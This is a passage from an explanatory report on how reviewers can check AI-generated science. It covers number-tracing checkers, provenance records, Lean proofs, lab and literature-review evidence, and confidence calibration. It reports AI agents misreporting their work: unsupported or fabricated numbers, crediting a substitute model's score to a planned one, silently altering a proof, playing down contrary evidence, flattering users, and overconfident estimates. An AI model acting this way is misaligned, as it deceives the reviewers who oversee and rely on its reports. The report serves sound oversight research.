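The obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for the number, accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. The files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported values to make them wrong, 88% of the false values still had a match.

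They therefore built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result it supposedly describes. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model. Applied to the GX7 sentence, it would work like this:

1. *Read the claim.* The checker takes the number 1.4 and the words around it. Suppose these include ten content words, among them "GX7", "hazard" and "ratio". For a number in a table, it would use the row label, column header and caption.
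2. *Find candidates.* It searches the result files that programs wrote during the run for values that round to 1.4. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it. Suppose it finds 1.38 under the label "adjusted, GX7, hazard ratio", and a timer reading of 1.4 seconds.
3. *Compare the words.* Each candidate gets a score:

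   score = shared words ÷ (√(all distinct words in claim and label) × √(words in claim))

The hazard ratio's label has four words and shares three with the claim, so its score is 3 ÷ (√11 × √10), or 0.29. The timer's label shares none and scores 0. A claim needs a score of at least 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the sentence with a slightly different number, such as 1.2 or 1.6. The true value has to score higher than every decoy. If another gene had a hazard ratio of 1.2, that decoy would score only 0.18, and the claim would pass. A claim that passes both tests is "certified". It is "untraced" if no suitable value matches, and "unattributed" in all other cases.

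Comparing the words guards against real values taken from the wrong place, and the decoys guard against coincidental matches. In the labelled sample, the word score alone was as precise as the full checker, but without the decoys the checker would have certified 19% of deliberately false values instead of 1.3%.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators had found 78 of those traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues finalized the checker's rules before labelling anything, and on papers set aside for a final test it was right on 27 of 29. But after correction for the sampling, it certified only about 23% of the results in the papers.

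A number that the checker does not certify may still be sound. Of the 126 results it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so a reviewer who treated "not certified" as "wrong" would reject more sound numbers than unsound ones. In the GX7 example, this could happen if the same file also held an unadjusted hazard ratio of 1.2 for GX7. The decoy 1.2 would then score 0.29 too, and the checker would not certify the sound number.

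Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the checker, recognised more of the traceable numbers (95%) but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's 7. Among numbers not used in tuning, both accepted the same 52, and 51 of those acceptances were correct. It seems sensible to accept the numbers that both accept and have a person check the rest, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not test this with reviewers.

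The human labels are uncertain. Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator blindly relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The count of traceable numbers may therefore be slightly too high. The papers come from a single benchmark in the physical and computational sciences, so the four-in-five figure may not hold for biology or medicine.

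On 99 of the benchmark's papers, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. The benchmark's AI judge rated Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper, so Opus 5.5 may have been more careful with its headline results than with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, but a human reviewer who checks only the headline number could also miss problems in the other numbers.

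A certified number can still mislead. The hazard ratio of 1.4 would be certified whether GX7 was the only gene tested or was picked from 166 because chance gave it the strongest result.

### Designs for structured records

A shared format would make such checks easier, because a reviewer or a program could find each item in a predictable place. The best-established format is W3C PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard. It describes how a result was produced in terms of entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). In the GX7 case, the patient table and the hazard ratio are entities, the survival analysis is an activity that used the table and generated the ratio, and the AI system is an agent. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to cover AI agents' prompts, responses and decisions, which W3C PROV was not designed to capture.

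PROV can show where a claim came from, but not whether the evidence supports it. Yin and colleagues point out that a sentence can come from an earlier draft and still have no support in the data it mentions. Their design therefore records each claim separately, with a link to its evidence and a verdict from the person or program that checked it. It also keeps rejected candidates and failed replications, so that negative results stay in the record. When a file is hidden, the record must still show that it exists, which is particularly important for medical data. Otherwise a reviewer of the GX7 study couldn't tell private patient records from missing ones. The design is still a proposal. Yin and colleagues suggest timing reviewers as they look for unsupported claims with and without such records, but they have not run the experiment.

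Two groups have built working systems on similar ideas. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCientist, an AI research system that tracks whether the cited sources support the idea, whether the code implements the idea, and whether the experiments support the claim. In a typical mismatch between idea and code, an agent plans an addition to an existing model, builds a replacement instead, and credits the replacement's score to the planned addition.

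Wang and colleagues audited claims from XCientist and three other systems on three computing tasks, and sorted each claim as supported, mismatched or impossible to verify from the record. Added up over all tasks and relations, the results were:

| | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCientist | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| Three other systems | 344 | 14 (4%) | 172 (50%) |

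The systems differed mainly in how much an auditor could verify. The other systems' unverifiable claims may well be true, so the audit is better evidence that XCientist keeps usable records than that it makes fewer errors. Among the claims an auditor could check against the records, XCientist still had fewer mismatches (3 of 336, against 14 of 172). But Wang and colleagues were auditing their own system, and each system was judged on its own claims, which would favor a system that made more modest ones.

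The other system, YouRA, from Woo and colleagues, keeps a central file of hypotheses, test results, pointers to evidence and failed attempts, and logs every change with its time and source. In later stages of the work, the system reads this file instead of relying on a long conversation history. When Woo and colleagues replaced the file with short summaries, AI judges' average score for the resulting papers fell by 0.95 to 1.32 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the underlying model. Two AI analysers agreed that 27 of YouRA's 30 papers were based on real data, compared with 17 and 11 of 30 for two rival systems.

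But better record-keeping did not clearly reduce false content. AI judges flagged suspected fabrications and errors in the papers. People checked a sample of these flags and confirmed about three quarters. On that basis, Woo and colleagues estimate 317 correct flags for YouRA, 298 for one rival and 429 for the other. The difference between 317 and 298 could easily be due to chance. The experiments also did not test whether the file helps a person review the result, only whether it helps the AI do research.

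Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, know of no widely accepted standard that paper submission systems use for machine-readable records of AI assistance. They propose that a conference or journal try one out.

### Is a complete record worth having?

One objection to requiring such a full record is that nobody will read it all. The code from a single Kosmos run is too long to read through, and a log of every prompt and response would be longer. DeBardeleben warns that a long debate among agents can leave their supervisor unable to tell what they concluded. Another objection is that the AI system produces much of the record itself, so reviewers should spend their time re-deriving the conclusion instead.

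Raw logs are too long, and the organisation of a record affects how many errors people find in it. Few reviewers need to read a structured record from start to finish, because they can search it for every final claim with no evidence behind it, or every claim whose number differs from its source. Summaries may also help. *Workflow Cards* (2026) condenses a run into a short document that covers the code version, computing environment, steps and main files, and marks any value that the system failed to capture. On 17 questions about a climate-forecasting project, the quality of language models' answers was nearly twice as high with the card as when the models had to query the database themselves. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) instead lets an AI agent answer plain-language questions about the full record. Both papers tested how well AI models use these records, so it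 is unknown whether scientists would benefit as much.

The worry about self-reporting is harder to answer. Yin and colleagues recommend logs that software can add to but not alter, with digital fingerprints that reveal later changes. These measures make it harder to change the record afterwards, but they don't help with a bad analysis that was recorded accurately.

Re-derivation can't reveal dropped analyses. An independent analyst who tested GX7 in the same 412 patients would probably get the same hazard ratio and never learn of the other 165 genes. The analyst would also need part of the package to begin, including the data and an exact statement of the claim.

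Testing GX7 in new patients would give much stronger evidence than either method. If a second study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a positive result multiplies the odds that GX7 matters by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, however many genes the system tried the first time. But the study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.4, it would need about 277 deaths, or roughly 635 patients if they died at the same rate as the first group. It would probably need more, because a gene picked as the best of many tends to look stronger than it is. A reviewer who can see the 165 other tests has good reason to ask for the second study before believing the result, or to decide that GX7 isn't worth the cost.

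## How does the evidence needed differ between mathematics, laboratory work and literature reviews?

For a computational analysis such as the GX7 example, a good run record gives a reviewer much of the evidence needed. Other fields need different evidence. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, while a hypothesis about living cells needs an experiment. There may be no decisive test of what a whole body of research shows. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, call such problems "verification-poor".

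### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its users write definitions, a theorem's statement and its proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to confirm that each step follows logically. Mathematicians call this formalisation. The kernel has had bugs, but according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, versions of it exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

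If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof and however many attempts failed first. The 165 other tests ruined the evidence for GX7, but 165 failed proof attempts would not weaken a later proof that the kernel accepts.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read in full. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it. They had confirmed that:

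1. the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct;
2. the code compiles, which dozens of people tried for themselves;
3. the code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools;
4. the proof is valid, according to several independently written checkers.

Only the first item takes mathematical judgement, and here experts had already vetted a version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. But many new theorems need definitions that nobody has formalised before, and a mistake in one can make the proof worthless. Suppose a definition of "stable network" accidentally includes two conditions that no network can meet together. Then "every stable network has property P" is true whatever P is, because there are no stable networks to contradict it, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

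A reviewer should also ask which axioms a proof uses, because Lean lets users add their own and has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing step. OpenAI made these checks easier when it released an earlier set of ten results in August 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file in that release that lists 12 main statements, each with its location in the code and the axioms behind it. To check the translation, a reviewer could read those 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

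### The paper may contain a different proof

AI developers often release a Lean proof alongside a paper in ordinary English, but the Lean proof may not confirm the paper's argument, as readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. Astra used the correct factoring, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The user then had a valid Lean proof of the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

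Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time, with a paper and a Lean version. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more about the input. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different argument.

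This does not show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the code matters most to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper. The Lean certificate covers only the final theorem and the steps in the code, so a bound that appears only in the paper still needs ordinary review.

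The final theorem can also be narrower than its publicity suggests. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) points out that OpenAI's result is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it, which is a different problem from the one without such a force. A reviewer has to read the formal statement to see which problem the proof solves.

### Checking the 722 manuscripts

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had a Lean version, according to the company's repository. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 families of results, chosen for the prominence of their problems. It found a formalised main result for 19 of them and only a formalised companion result for five more.

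Even a formalised result can cover less than the manuscript claims. The manuscript on the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, addresses both the symmetric and the general case, but Xie lists only the symmetric case as formalised. Xie relied on AI readings of the manuscripts and did not compile the Lean code, so the survey's labels are a guide to what needs checking.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that two others depended on the same construction. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations in those 14. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign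 error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker from Liu's research circle, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. Eleven papers are too few to give an error rate, Liu has a stake in the tool, and a mistake in a proof does not always make its conclusion wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious.

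Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. These failures matter a great deal in judging whether an unformalised proof is likely to be correct, but have no bearing on whether a formalised theorem is true. Suppose the model correctly solved 300 of the roughly 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of the 374 convincing proofs, or about one in five, would be wrong.

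Unformalised proofs must also be readable, because an expert's reading is the main check they get. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told *Scientific American* that the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

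In at least one later case, outside reviewers cannot read the proof. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang-Mills problem, a question about the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

### New, important and understood

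Reviewers can't use Lean to check whether a theorem is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Liu notes that one of the problems turned out to be an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern in the OpenAI manuscripts. To judge novelty, a reviewer needs the nearest earlier results and an account of what the new proof adds.

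People who know the field have to judge how important a result is. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps, for three or more dimensions. A proof assistant confirmed the counterexample within a day. But Liu adds that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

Mathematicians may also learn very little from a correct proof at first. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in his own proof, and that other researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow. Before awarding its $1 million prize for the problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

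### Laboratory work: a plausible idea is only a start

No program can check a biological conclusion the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a formal proof. When an AI system proposes a mechanism or a drug, the reviewer needs to know what result would have counted against the proposal and whether an experiment could have produced it. The reviewer also needs the controls, such as untreated cells handled the same way, to rule out other causes.

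The same positive result from the same experiment can justify different levels of confidence, depending on why the candidate was chosen. In a test as strong as the second GX7 study, a positive result multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by 16. If half of the candidates chosen for similar reasons are real, a candidate that tests positive is 94% likely to be real. If only one in ten is real, the probability is 64%.

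Experts aren't very good at judging research ideas that haven't been carried out, as Si and colleagues found in two studies of AI research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), specialists in language technology rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of other specialists. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

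Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The AI was a 2024 model and the ideas could be tested entirely in code, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer systems or to biology. Reviewers will probably still face proposals that sound original and exciting but have weaknesses that stay hidden until someone tries them.

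### Who chose, who ran the experiment

Research with Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, both published in *Nature* in 2026, included laboratory tests. People did part of the work in each case, and a reviewer needs to know which part before crediting the AI with the result.

Co-Scientist uses several AI agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), which first described the system, reports tests on new uses for existing drugs, new drug targets and the spread of antibiotic resistance. DeBardeleben notes that experts chose which proposals to test in the laboratory. A successful test is therefore evidence about a particular drug or target, and about the AI and the experts working together. To find out whether the AI's ranking helped, researchers would also have to test some proposals it ranked low, or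 some the experts picked without it.

Robin did more of the reasoning. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then suggested drugs and a way to test them. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. The process led to ripasudil, an existing eye drug that increased the cells' uptake of debris.

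The experiment supports the claim that ripasudil has this effect on cells in a dish. The claim that it treats the disease would need trials in patients. A reviewer should distinguish the two claims, because most readers will take away the second. Robin's analysis also depends on measurements that people made, so the reviewer needs the laboratory protocol and the raw measurements as well as Robin's code.

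### Did the AI find it or receive it?

A laboratory can confirm an effect without showing that it is new. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in DNA around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Anthropic says nobody had described the pattern before and compares it to the pattern that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some biologists objected that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

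Researchers in Copenhagen had a different complaint. They told the *New York Times* that they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

The agents could have arrived at the pattern in at least three ways. They might have worked it out from public DNA sequences or found a description of it during their search. Or the model might have learned about it in training, if its training data included conversations like the ones the Copenhagen researchers had with it. Anthropic's final report could look the same in all three cases. The pattern would be equally real in each, but only the first would be a discovery by the AI.

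A log of the agents' inputs and searches would distinguish between the first two possibilities. It would not rule out the third, because a model can use what it learned in training without looking anything up. To rule that out, a reviewer would need to know what the model was trained on, and usually only the developer can say. The Copenhagen account does not by itself show that the group's findings reached the agents, but it does mean that Anthropic's statement is not enough to establish that the discovery was independent.

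Co-Scientist's work on antibiotic resistance is easier to judge. Scientists at Imperial College London had already found, but not published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They put the question to Co-Scientist, and its top hypothesis matched their answer. They had also given it background material, including their own earlier paper about the same pieces of DNA. Because this input is known, a reader can compare the paper with the hypothesis to judge how large a step the AI took.

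Mathematicians have had similar disputes. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were also working on the Navier-Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, Infobae reports. A Lean proof can't help settle such a dispute because it doesn't show where the ideas came from.

### Literature reviews: what is missing matters most

A reviewer can check a single statement in a literature review by reading the cited paper. The overall conclusion is harder to check because it also depends on the papers the review left out and on how much weight it gave to the rest. The reviewer therefore needs the search terms and databases, the list of excluded papers with reasons, and each study's quality grade.

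Suppose 40 studies are relevant to a question, and an AI system has a 95% chance of finding each one. It will miss two on average, and the chance that it misses none is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Missing two studies may matter little if they resemble the other 38. But if the system tends to miss studies that disagree with the rest, perhaps because they use different terms, the conclusion could be wrong even though every citation is accurate.

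A reviewer needs a list of the excluded papers to check whether the system wrongly rejected any relevant ones. Suppose the system screened 1,660 papers and rejected 1,580. The reviewer reads 300 of the rejected papers, picked at random, and finds none relevant. This is reassuring, but as many as 14 relevant papers could remain among the rejected ones at the 95% confidence level.

### Thirteen climate scientists and an AI draft

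Buck and colleagues tested an AI assistant on a real question of this kind. Thirteen climate scientists, all co-authors of the study, used it to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini models, and several of the other authors work for Google. It wrote an outline, which the scientists revised, and then a full draft based on a collection of about 1,660 papers. The scientists took the report through 104 versions over five weeks in late 2025.

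Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 (94%) had a counterpart in the final report. A counterpart only had to share the sentence's theme, so the 123 may include sentences whose claims the scientists changed. Of the final report's 288 sentences, 168 (58%) had no counterpart in the draft.

The scientists' two most important corrections were about the strength of the evidence. They contradicted the draft's claim of full scientific consensus that the AMOC was weakening, and they lowered its confidence that human activity was the cause from medium to low. They also added studies the draft had missed, including measurements of ocean heat that suggest the circulation has been more stable than previously thought. Buck and colleagues observed that the assistant tended to play down such conflicts. A reviewer who only checked that each citation supported its sentence could have missed this problem, because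 the draft left out the relevant evidence.

In a survey afterwards, the 13 scientists answered as follows:

| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| Quality of the report | 8 satisfied, 3 neutral, 2 wanted more work |
| Speed-up from the AI | 2–3 times: 7; 4–6 times: 1; 7–10 times: 1; more than 10 times: 4 |
| Mental effort | 8 lower, 4 higher, 1 the same |
| Whether the AI's draft anchored their thinking | 4 agreed, 3 disagreed, 6 neutral |
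| Trust in the AI | 9 partial, 4 none, 0 full |
| Whether the AI was too ready to agree with them | 8 saw this, 3 did not, 2 unsure |

The answers on speed should be read with some caution. The scientists logged about 46.5 hours in total and estimated that similar work would normally take 100 to 200 hours or more, which is a speed-up of roughly two to four times, far less than the tenfold gain four of them reported. The logged hours also exclude any work done outside the tool.

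The bigger gap is that the study had no control group writing the same assessment without AI, so it can't show whether starting from a machine's draft made the report better or worse. The scientists caught two serious overstatements, but nobody knows how many they missed. They were also leading experts who had been told to rewrite the text. A single reviewer with an afternoon to check a finished report might well catch less.

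### The RAISE guidance

The RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) guidance sets out what review teams should do when they use AI tools. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, endorsed it in 2025 in a joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, review teams remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They should be able to show that the AI did not weaken the review's methods, and they should report any use in which it made or suggested a judgement, such as whether a study was eligible or how prone it was to bias.

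These recommendations are not evidence that following them makes reviews more accurate, but authors who follow them would disclose the information that a reviewer of the AMOC report would want most. Gemini selected the papers behind the first full draft, and a reviewer who knew this would have good reason to look for contrary studies among the papers it left out.

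## What should a confidence estimate say, and do reviewers judge better with one?

Checking a conclusion against its run record takes time. A reviewer could save some of that time by accepting claims with high confidence estimates, such as "90% confident", and checking only the rest. This works only if the reviewer knows what the 90% refers to and if the number tends to be higher for true claims than for false ones.

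### Four readings of "90% confident"

Suppose the AI system in the GX7 example adds "90% confident" to its report that high expression of the gene predicts shorter survival. The number could refer to at least four things, and a reviewer with the full record might give each a very different chance:

| What the 90% might refer to | Reviewer's own estimate |
|---|---|
| Rerunning the code gives a hazard ratio of 1.4 | 98% |
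| The analysis is sound, and other reasonable analyses of the same patients give a similar ratio | 85% |
| A second study in new patients also finds the association | 49% |
| GX7 itself makes the disease deadlier | 29% |

The first two estimates are simply assumed. The other two depend on how many of the 166 genes that the system tested really predict survival. Suppose one in ten does. With 180 deaths, the study had about a 62% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.4, and a 5% chance of a false positive. The odds that a gene which passed is real are then

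(1 ÷ 9) × (0.62 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.4 to 1, or 58%

If the second study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, its chance of a positive result is 0.58 × 0.80 + 0.42 × 0.05, or about 49%. If half of the genes that predict survival drive the disease and the other half only accompany it, the explanation has a 29% chance of being true. Both figures assume a sound analysis, so any doubt about the analysis lowers them.

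The right confidence estimate also depends on how the claim is worded. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) calls a claim "calibrated" when its wording is no stronger than the evidence. For example, it replaces the claim that a system called The AI Scientist "autonomously performs scientific discovery" with the claim that the system automates much of the work of producing machine-learning papers and can reach workshop standard under restricted conditions. Similarly, "GX7 was associated with shorter survival in these 412 patients" deserves far more confidence than "GX7 predicts survival".

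A single number for a whole report is even harder to interpret. Kosmos's average accuracy, for example, was much higher than its accuracy for interpretations. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) treats belief in a hypothesis as a single probability, but acknowledges that this is a simplification. Reviewers need a separate estimate for each claim and the result that would show the claim to be false.

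### Scoring the estimates

An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true, so that about 90% of the claims it states at 90% are right. The Brier score measures how far the estimates are from what happened. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that this scoring rewards honesty, because a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence.

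Expected calibration error measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy. An evaluator sorts the claims into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of true claims in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more claims. The result can change with the choice of bands.

Suppose a system states 50 claims at 90% and 35 of them are true. Its Brier score, compared with the score it would have had by stating 70%, is:

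stated at 90%: (35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9²) ÷ 50 = 0.25

stated at 70%: (35 × 0.3² + 15 × 0.7²) ÷ 50 = 0.21

The calibration error is 0.20 in the first case and zero in the second. The overconfident system's Brier score is no better than that of a system that answers "50%" to everything.

This overstatement can reverse a reviewer's decision. Suppose that accepting a true claim gains a laboratory one unit, accepting a false one costs it four, and rejecting a claim gains or costs nothing. Accepting a claim that has probability *p* of being true is then worth

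*p* − 4 × (1 − *p*)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. At the stated 90%, each acceptance looks worth half a unit, so the reviewer accepts all 50 and expects to gain 25 units. The laboratory actually loses 25, because 35 − 4 × 15 = −25. Had the system stated 70%, the reviewer would have rejected the claims or tested them first.

With only 50 outcomes, the 95% confidence interval for the system's true success rate runs from about 56% to 81%, so the laboratory can't quite rule out that such claims clear the threshold.

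### Why good calibration isn't enough

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong. The same is true of a system that gives 70% to all 50 claims above.

Suppose the system instead assigns 90% confidence to 30 of the claims, of which 27 are true, and 40% to the other 20, of which 8 are true. It is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score falls to 0.15. A reviewer who accepts only the 30 high-scoring claims gains 27 − 4 × 3 = 15 units.

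The usual measure of this ability to separate true from false is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The system that assigns 70% to every claim gets 0.5, and the one that uses two levels gets 0.79.

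Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate among accepted answers to 5%, a user had to discard 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the user still had to discard about 28% of them. The published values come mostly from older models answering without a search tool, so current systems may do better. But if the range is roughly right, a reviewer who accepts only high-confidence claims will have to check or reject a large share of the sound ones.

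Confidence scores can also rank claims usefully even when they are far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They later removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model had given the remaining 87 an average probability of 62%, but it settled only nine (10%).

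The model's Brier score was 0.35 (lower is better). Forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10% would have scored 0.09. Still, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, although with nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. A mathematician could reasonably use these forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but shouldn't treat a forecast of 80% as an 80% chance of success.

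Part of the overconfidence may come from the selection, because a model that lists only the problems it rates as likely to be solved will tend to list the ones it has overrated. The forecasts estimate whether the model will find a proof, whereas a reviewer with a finished proof wants to know whether it is correct.

### How systems produce the number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the quality of the estimates varies widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, calculations, and questions that only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the 0.1875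 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a reviewer can't infer one quality from the other.

Newer models can still be very overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had AI agents answer 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. The answers it gave at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence, and 95% of them were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5 became slightly overconfident and Sol stayed about as overconfident.

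Sánchez's automatic grader sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because its format differed from the answer key's, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". So the real gaps are probably smaller. The questions test finding and combining facts in documents, which is only part of what a scientific agent does.

Stated confidence can also depend on the prompt. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of overconfidence when a prompt gives the model the role of an expert, as a prompt for a scientific agent might well do. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models on judging whether a text is faithful to its source. It found that the most recent models' judgements fit their stated confidence better than earlier models' did, although a model can be consistent in this way and still be wrong.

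A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read the probability of each letter. For a short answer, the evaluator can ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "true". Many companies don't give users access to these probabilities, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that training on human feedback can distort them. The method also suits short answers better than research reports. The probability of a sentence depends partly on its wording, so a true claim that is worded unusually can get a low probability.

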